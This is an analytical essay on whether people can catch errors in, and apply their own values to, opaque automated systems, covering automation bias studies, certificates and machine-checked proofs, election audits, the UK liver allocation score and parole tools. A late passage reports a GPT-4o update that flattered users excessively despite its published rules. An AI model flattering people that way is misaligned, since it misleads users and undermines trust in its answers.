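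Training people to be critical of AI does not seem to stop them from following its errors. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a language model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did so.

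Reviewers in these experiments see far more errors than a hospital would accept from a real product, so the experiments may exaggerate how much harm automation bias does overall. They may also understate how often a reviewer misses a given error, because someone who sees one mistake in a thousand cases has less reason to look for mistakes than someone who sees one in three.

Other studies directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates videos of teaching. They caught 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they noticed a problem. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist working with a team of AI agents detected between 12 and 26 per cent of the errors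 that one group of agents introduced.

A catch rate of 44 per cent would be less useful for a system that is usually right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers with the same rates as those experts would catch 44 of the errors and object to 990 correct outputs. Only about one objection in 23 would be justified, and the institution would need a way to tell which ones were.

### Does it help to see how the model works?

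Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it reached its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, in which participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

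People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though most would have done better by copying them. This counts against an assumption in Hatherley and colleagues' case for readable medical tools, that doctors would follow such tools more often.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see that figure in the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, seemingly because of information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before learning about the model, people who had seen the formula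 corrected the model better than those who had not. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without the note.

Clinicians had similar trouble in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones, and gave half of the clinicians heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

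| | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Although the heatmaps showed this fault on the screen, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

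Explanations in words may work better than heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the language model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning.

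Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because the model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the quality of the advice was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that may explain these mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. For example, if an explanation quotes the line of a blood test that rules out a disease, the doctor can look up that line, whereas a doctor shown a coloured patch on an X-ray has to read the X-ray again.

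### Disagreeing with a system that is usually right

When a reviewer disagrees with a system that has an excellent record but gives no reasons, the reviewer has little information for judging whether the system has made a mistake. The reviewer still has to judge each disagreement, because always deferring would make the review pointless and always overruling would make the system pointless.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 230 times. The system will be right in 190 of these (0.95 × 0.20 × 1,000) and the reviewer in 40 (0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000). A reviewer who knows both records should expect to be wrong in 83 per cent of disagreements, however convincing each case feels. But those disagreements include 40 of the system's 50 errors,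 and a reviewer who always deferred to the system would miss all 40.

The calculation changes if the reviewer is much more reliable on some cases than on others. If experience shows that the reviewer is right 99 per cent of the time about a particular kind of case, then by the same method the reviewer has an 84 per cent chance of being right when they disagree with the system about such a case. The doctors who knew how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma were in this position, because the network lacked that information. Reviewers can therefore help most where they have information that the system does not, provided they can recognise those cases.

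The form of a system's output can make its errors harder to catch. Barot (2024) points out in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* that a reviewer would usually have to redo the inference behind a numerical score to replace it with a better one. A judge who reads that a defendant has a risk of 7 out of 10 can accept or ignore the number, but has no obvious grounds for changing it to 5. Reviewers may also have a personal reason to defer to the system, because they can point to its record if they follow it but will have to explain themselves if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

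### Handlers and practical judgement

Two recent proposals would prepare people for this position. Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes about military AI, compares opaque systems to dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog acts as it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that people who work with opaque systems in war or medicine should likewise think of themselves as "handlers" instead of users. They would be present while developers train the system, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would decide when to use it, take responsibility for the results, and help investigate failures.

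Wood admits that the analogy has limits. The same fault can appear in every copy of a networked system at once, whereas one dog's fear doesn't affect every other dog. Soldiers may also become too attached to robots, like one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one.

Familiarity also goes out of date whenever a developer replaces the model, and a handler's "gut feelings" are only as good as the feedback that formed them. Trying to break the system during training provides feedback, because the handler sees each failure immediately. This seems the strongest part of the proposal, and some evidence supports it. Barot describes an experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues showed people selected examples of a system's successes and failures, including cases where it was confident and wrong. The participants became better at deciding when to leave a question to the system.

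Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, focus on the earlier decision of whether to use an opaque system at all, and their default is not to. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles, but only if she would otherwise be too overloaded to make her other decisions well, and if no simpler system or colleague could do the work. In their view, someone who does not understand the system well enough to set limits on it should not deploy it.

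The default is sensible, but the exception depends on people judging their own limits under pressure, when tiredness may already have affected their judgement. Wood and Rebera would remove people who can't do this from such decisions, and they list automation bias among the human limits that should restrict how people use these systems. Their claim that experts are extremely good at noticing what matters is harder to reconcile with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms they could otherwise read.

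Changes to the reviewer's task have better experimental support so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

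The gains can be larger when the reviewer has specific facts to confirm. US courts issue default judgments when a defendant, often someone who owes money, does not respond to a lawsuit. The court must still check that the paperwork meets certain requirements, such as the right address and a debt that is not too old. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant documents for each requirement, so a reviewer who doubts it can check the source. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by about five percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about the debt's balance at the time the lender wrote it off.

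### A second system as the checker

An institution could also have another system check for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have caught most of the errors by objecting to every sentence.

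Extra checkers add much less if their mistakes are not independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification. They ran all 27 programs on a million test cases and found that several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers got them wrong. Language models that have learned from much of the same text may well have this problem too.

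### Answers that come with a proof

Some programs, called certifying algorithms, return each answer with a certificate, which is evidence that the answer is right. A person or a much simpler program can use the certificate to check the answer without trusting or understanding the original program.

Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Division shows that 21 does divide both, since 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21. To show that no larger number does, the program adds a certificate:

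7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The check takes a minute by hand, and it would be just as conclusive if the answer had come from a neural network or a guess.

The same idea works for practical problems. Suppose a hospital asks a program to fill ten shifts using a list of when each doctor can work, and no doctor can take more than one shift. The program fills nine and reports that filling all ten is impossible. Its certificate names two of the shifts and shows that only one doctor on the list is available for either. A manager can check this against the list in seconds. A theorem guarantees that a certificate of this kind exists whenever the shifts cannot all be filled, though it may involve a larger group of shifts and doctors.

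Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour certificates after a program in their software library failed. The program was meant to decide whether a network of points and lines could be drawn on a flat page without any lines crossing, and it wrongly answered "no" for a network that could be drawn that way. They replaced it with a program that gives a certificate with each answer, either a drawing for a "yes" or a part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible for a "no". The new program could still contain bugs, but checking the certificate would expose a wrong answer.

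### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most general kind of certificate, because a full proof can establish almost any result. AI-written proofs can be long and hard to understand, but a person does not have to understand a proof written in a formal language such as Lean to know that it is valid. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not the model that found the proof.

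People can rely on a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, without knowing how an AI model found it. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a proof in Lean. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and that proof also passed Lean.

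A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. If someone mistranslated the conjecture into Lean, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires an expert who knows what the conjecture means.

Engineers can also prove that software has certain properties. Such proofs used to take a lot of work, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Closed-box testing could not show this for so many inputs. But the proof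 covers only that property, and a program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong dose.

### Software independence in elections

Paper ballots let officials check an election result without trusting the software that counted the votes. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, proposed that voting systems should be *software-independent*, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. A machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because it could display one choice and record another, with no other record to compare. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, since officials can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest and Wack called a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election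 again.

Officials do not usually have to recount everything. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. One method, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, works as follows for two candidates when the reported winner has 55 per cent of the vote:

1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the number by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.5) if the ballot is for the reported winner, and by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.5) if it is for the other candidate.
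3. Stop and confirm the result if the number reaches 20. If it shows no sign of doing so, count all the ballots by hand.

If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the number does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, and it is lower if the reported winner lost. So when the reported outcome is wrong, for whatever reason, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full count.

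If the reported share is correct, the officials will need to check about 600 ballots on average, whether there are 100,000 voters or 100 million. For a winner with 51 per cent, they would need to check about 15,000. The audit checks only one outcome, which takes far less evidence than showing that the software would be right in nearly every election.

An audit of paper ballots can be relied on to catch errors only if officials keep every ballot safe between the vote and the audit, and each ballot shows what the voter wanted. Some machines print the ballot after the voter chooses on a screen, which leaves the voter to catch any error. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2020 by running a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 7 per cent of voters reported the error to a poll worker.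 Voters who mark the paper themselves avoid this problem. They can also follow the whole process without expertise, which Germany's constitutional court has treated as a requirement.

### Why a parole decision is different

To catch errors, a human reviewer or an independent check needs a clear specification of what counts as correct, an easy way to test the output against it, and a result before the harm is done. Parole decisions rarely meet any of these conditions.

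| Output | What counts as correct | How to test it | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step follows the rules | Run a proof checker and read the theorem | Before anyone relies on it |
| Hospital roster | No other roster fills more shifts | Compare the certificate with the list of doctors | Before the first shift |
| Election result | The candidate with the most votes wins | Inspect a random sample of ballots | Before the winner takes office |
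| Prediction for parole | People disagree | Release the prisoner and wait | After any new crime |

A parole board might want to prevent any new arrest, only violent crime, or only crimes within two years, and it may also care about how much of the sentence the prisoner has served. Even if everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent arrests within two years, no evidence available on the day of the decision could prove whether this prisoner would be arrested. If the board releases the prisoner, it finds out too late to prevent the crime. If it refuses, it never finds out what the prisoner would have done, so it can't see when a wrong prediction has kept someone in prison.

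Human review is also weakest in this situation, because the reviewer gets little feedback and cannot look up the right answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. In one trial, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Some studies have found that judges often override such tools, and one from 2025 found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges may have useful knowledge that the tool lacks, but a judge about to overrule it has no easy way to tell whether they belong to that subset.

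A court can still check part of the decision by comparing the prisoner's age and record with the original documents, and by recalculating the score if its formula is public. This would catch errors such as a clerk entering another person's convictions, but a score without such errors could still be wrong about the prisoner.

A partial check is more valuable when it can block the worst outcomes. A hardware interlock on a radiation machine can prevent overdoses without calculating the right dose for each patient. It only needs a limit that no patient should exceed and a way to stop the beam before the dose passes that limit. The makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine removed the hardware interlocks that earlier models had used to prevent overdoses and relied on software instead.

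## Can people still apply their own values to what the system decides?

Two members of a parole board can agree that a prisoner has a 20 per cent chance of arrest within two years and still disagree about release. One thinks that preventing one crime doesn't justify holding four harmless people, and the other thinks it does. They disagree about a value judgement, which is a choice about what matters and how much. A system that recommends release or refusal has one answer built in. The person who chose it is often a developer who has never met the board, and the board may not realise that there was a choice.

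### The threshold rule

Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a patient has cancer, and a hospital must decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which means calling back someone healthy, and *M* the cost of a miss, which means sending home someone with cancer. The costs can include fear and pain as well as money. If correct decisions cost nothing, calling the patient back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and sending them home has an expected cost of *pM*. Calling back is better when

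*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the hospital should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of cancer is sent home under the first threshold and called back under the second, although the program's estimate is the same.

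Suppose that 700 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a 2 per cent chance of cancer, 200 have a 20 per cent chance and 100 have a 60 per cent chance.

| Threshold | Called back | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 54 | 40 | 90.6% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 100 | 14 | 200 | 78.6% |

A buyer who compared accuracy would choose the higher threshold, because accuracy counts every error equally. A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should choose the lower one. Its errors would then be as bad as 326 false alarms, compared with 526 at the higher threshold.

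The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out a developer's values from the threshold they chose. Acting at a threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, which is four times as bad for an alert at 20 per cent and 99 times as bad for an alert at 1 per cent. A hospital can ask for the threshold and do this calculation even if the model is completely opaque. But if the system reports only "recall" or "no recall" and the developer keeps the threshold secret, the hospital is applying the developer's values without knowing what they are.

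This assumes that the probabilities are right, meaning that about one in five patients with a score of 20 per cent has cancer. It also assumes that everyone would weigh a missed cancer against unnecessary tests in the same way, though a frail patient may dread further tests more than a healthy one does.

### Predicting the wrong thing

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists can avoid such value judgements by reporting a probability and letting whoever has to act decide how high it must be before acting. This works only if the probability is about what people care about.

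In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, using cost as a proxy, or easier-to-measure substitute, for need. Sick people usually cost more, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where hospitals enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

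The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its cost predictions would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone advises anyone buying such a system to ask what it optimises and whether that is what they care about. A vendor can answer this without explaining the system's calculations.

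### Choices too numerous to trace

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg raised a harder problem in 2010, using climate models as their example. A large climate model has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, added by generations of scientists. At each stage the scientists decided what to get right first, such as global temperature before regional rainfall, and which processes to approximate. These priorities reflected what people thought important at the time, and they still affect which of the model's predictions are good and how certain those predictions look. Nobody can now trace the effect of every choice and subtract it. If Biddle and Winsberg are right, Jeffrey's proposal fails, because the probability contains value judgements before anyone chooses a threshold.

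Wendy Parker replied in 2014 that many of these choices are practical. Scientists may use a piece of code because they already have it, or because better code would take too long to run. Parker also pointed out that scientists can report a range, or just say that something is "likely", and that different modelling choices often won't change such a rough estimate. Gregor Betz had similarly argued that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt.

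These replies work well for advice to governments about the climate, but less well for a program that must rank patients, because a cautious range for each patient would leave many of them tied. The developers of such a program can build the model in several reasonable ways and check whether the order changes. People need to trace the modelling choices only if it does. Somebody then has to decide between the versions, and whoever wrote the code should not make that decision by default.

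### The British liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers shows how much a small technical choice can matter. Since 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered about half of all donor livers to named patients across the country. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra life from one. It chose the third, called benefit.

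That was a value judgement, and officials made it fairly openly. A working group began comparing the options in 2013 and recommended benefit a year later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the body that runs the scheme. For each liver, a formula gives every eligible patient a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

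The liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. But the formula counts survival only over the next five years, because the developers had good data for that period and not for longer.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 5 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 30 years and the older one 11. If only the first 5 years count, the younger patient gains nothing and the older one gains 4 years.

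The effect on real patients is less extreme but still large. In 2024 researchers modelled the score using records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures.

| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
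| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out another effect of the five-year limit. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a new liver is about four and a half years for nearly everyone. Differences between patients' scores therefore come mostly from how soon they would die without a transplant. The health service adopted the scheme to maximise benefit, but in practice it ranks patients mainly by need. The service's chief nurse therefore described the scheme more accurately than the official account does when defending it to the BBC as a way to help "those who are most in need".

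### Who noticed, and what followed

A patient group noticed the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began, and told officials that the five-year limit would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why nobody acted on the warning.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who was waiting for a liver, learned by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She then found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed her how the score treated younger patients. The Financial Times reported her story in November 2023. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* found that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients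 over 60, compared with a gap of about 40 days for those aged 26 to 39 under the old system. The headline is wrong because the gap, not the wait, had roughly quadrupled, but the change was still large.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, so for about three years it rarely directed livers to cancer patients. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) alerted other doctors to the problem in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the score's estimates in October 2022.

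The score uses ordinary regression formulas, which a statistician can read, rather than a neural network. But it has separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, based on different data, and reading either one would not show how they compare. Finding the fault required calculating scores for invented or past patients with both formulas.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by the scheme's developers, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves lives but suspect that part of the gain came from sharing livers nationally.

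Counting more years might not put younger patients far ahead, either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant added 6.43 years of life for patients aged 30 to 49 and 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, but 4.93 for those aged 18 to 29. These estimates cover a limited period, so they probably understate the benefit to the youngest. Still, anyone who wants to give young adults clear priority may need a further argument, such as that they have lived fewer years. Some doctors also argue that younger patients are more often born with liver disease, while older ones more often develop it through drinking. The formula reflects neither argument, and people would certainly disagree about how much weight to give them.

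The health service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) reports that seven patient organisations asked for the calculation to cover a longer period of survival and include a measure of quality of life, and for independent experts to check it. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its response to the draft report, describes the committee's main recommendations, which were to rank patients by need, stop using age as an unadjusted factor, let patients appeal, and provide a tool for calculating the scores. The committee had finished by December 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter in *The Lancet*, as joint leader of the work to carry out the changes. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used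 the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its 22 factors.

### Four tests

The liver case suggests four questions to ask about any system that makes important decisions:

1. Can people state what the system aims at, including any proxy it uses?
2. Can they change its trade-offs?
3. Can they see who would gain and lose from a change before they make it?
4. Can they overrule the system in a particular case?

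The liver score did badly on all four. Its official aim was public, but few people understood that the five-year limit had changed that aim. A committee could alter the formula, but PSC Support complains that some agreed changes had waited more than five years. Statisticians could see the effect of a change, and NHS Blood and Transplant compared 14 simulations when preparing an update. Patients, however, had to rely on a calculator built by someone outside the service. Doctors could decline a liver for a patient but could not move that patient up the list, and there was no appeal.

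People can apply their own values more easily to other parts of the same scheme. Some patients need a transplant for reasons that the score does not capture well, such as severe itching. The scheme randomly selects about 10 per cent of livers for these patients and ranks most of the patients by waiting time. Anyone can understand that figure and argue that it should be 5 or 15 per cent, and officials review it regularly. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to individual hospitals, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients whom the score puts at a disadvantage. Doctors could show favouritism, but a patient can at least ask them for a reason.

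### Do published principles for language models pass?

Some companies publish the principles they train their language models to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents are much easier to read than a survival formula, so they do fairly well on the first test. They also explain whose instructions the model should follow when a company and a user want different things.

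However, much of the weighing is left to the model. A principle may require it to be helpful and avoid harm without specifying how many harmless medical questions it should refuse to avoid one dangerous answer. The model's behaviour still implies some ratio, as a cancer program's threshold does. Testers could estimate that ratio by asking the model increasingly risky questions and recording when it starts to refuse.

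Users and businesses can adjust a model's behaviour within limits, but only the company that trains the model can change its principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. Only about half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can write principles for a model, but it gave them no power to make Anthropic use them.

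Language models do worst on the third test. Officials who change a number in the liver formula can use a simulation to see who moves up the list. When a company changes a sentence in its principles, the effect depends on training, and may be slight or unexpected. OpenAI's principles already included a rule against flattering people, but in April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered them so much that the company withdrew it within days. The tests OpenAI used to decide on the release had not measured flattery.

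Whether people can overrule a language model depends on how an institution uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer, but a job applicant rejected by the same model must accept the decision unless the employer provides a way to challenge it.

### When opacity is a choice

The liver score was hard for patients to understand partly because nobody had tried very hard to explain it. In other cases, companies have deliberately withheld information from people. Cofone describes nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a support tool, but journalists found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of its predictions. The insurer stopped paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. A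 Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care had more than doubled after it began using the program.

Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone argues that gaming is a real danger only if people can easily change the disclosed factors without really improving what the system is meant to measure. Someone who pays bills on time to raise a credit score, for example, has become a better borrower. And few 80-year-olds could use knowledge of how a program weighed their age to fake a slower recovery from a stroke.

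Secrecy can also be partial. An insurer can publish how often it refuses care and how often it reverses a refusal on appeal without revealing its code. It can also show the code to auditors who promise confidentiality. Publishing the refusal rate alone might have exposed the problems with nH Predict years earlier.

*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) treats all inscrutability as a choice. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and can explain why. The claim that inscrutability is always a choice is too strong for neural networks, but people can always ask an institution why it decided to use a system. A hospital that cannot explain a particular output can still explain why it thought the system was good enough, and if it has no such explanation, it should not be using the system.

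### Are people owed reasons?

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited, among other reasons, a high risk score from a program called COMPAS. Because the program's formula is secret, Loomis and his lawyer could see the score but not how the program had reached it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence.

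*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) separates three objections to opaque decisions. The decisions may be worse because nobody can find the mistakes, they may hide forbidden grounds such as race, or they may be illegitimate because in some settings the way an official reaches a decision matters as much as the result. Better testing could in principle answer the first two objections, but the third would remain even if a program were fair and more accurate than any judge.

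Philosophers have defended this third objection in different ways. John Danaher argued in 2016 that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in making them and understand how officials reach them. Otherwise, citizens are in much the same position as people ruled by experts, however good the results.

Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that to look after their own interests, people need to know an institution's rules in advance, so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how it applied them, so that they can contest mistakes. A woman who has been refused a loan can't correct a false record if she doesn't know which records the bank used.

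Seth Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, because citizens must be able to judge whether those who hold power over them have a right to it and use it properly. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that because people have no realistic alternative to courts and police, these institutions must be competent, be designed to serve those who depend on them, and give the public evidence of both. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* concludes that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

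Vredenburgh's argument requires an account of how the rules applied to one person, while Lazar's could be satisfied by a public account of what a system is for, how it works in general and who is accountable for it.

A sceptic could reply that accuracy and a chance to appeal are enough, because a prisoner mainly wants the right decision and a way to reverse a wrong one. People accept verdicts from juries, which, as Chesterman notes, do not have to give reasons. Kroll also opposes an individual right to explanation, because explaining one decision cannot reveal how a system treats a group. Obermeyer's study supports Kroll, since no explanation of a single patient's score would have shown that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

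People seldom appeal when they do not know what went wrong, which weakens the reply. According to the lawsuit over nH Predict, the insurer reversed about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that is at most 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate does not show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. But if even one in ten of the other refusals was wrong, appeals corrected at most 18 errors and left almost 1,000 uncorrected.

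Accuracy and a right to appeal are probably enough when a bank blocks a card payment, since the customer notices at once and can fix the problem with a phone call. The case for giving reasons is much stronger when people cannot go elsewhere, would struggle to recognise a mistake, or might reject the standard being applied. Decisions about criminal sentences, welfare payments and donated livers each meet at least two of these conditions.

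### Where courts have drawn the line

Courts have disagreed about who must be able to understand a system. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the strictest test in March 2009, in a case about machines that some two million people had used to vote in the 2005 federal election. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge, and that official tests of sample machines could not replace such checks. The machines failed because they recorded votes only in electronic memory. There was no evidence that they had miscounted, and the court let the election result stand. A machine could pass if it also produced a paper record that voters could check, which is one way to achieve the software independence that Rivest and Wack proposed.

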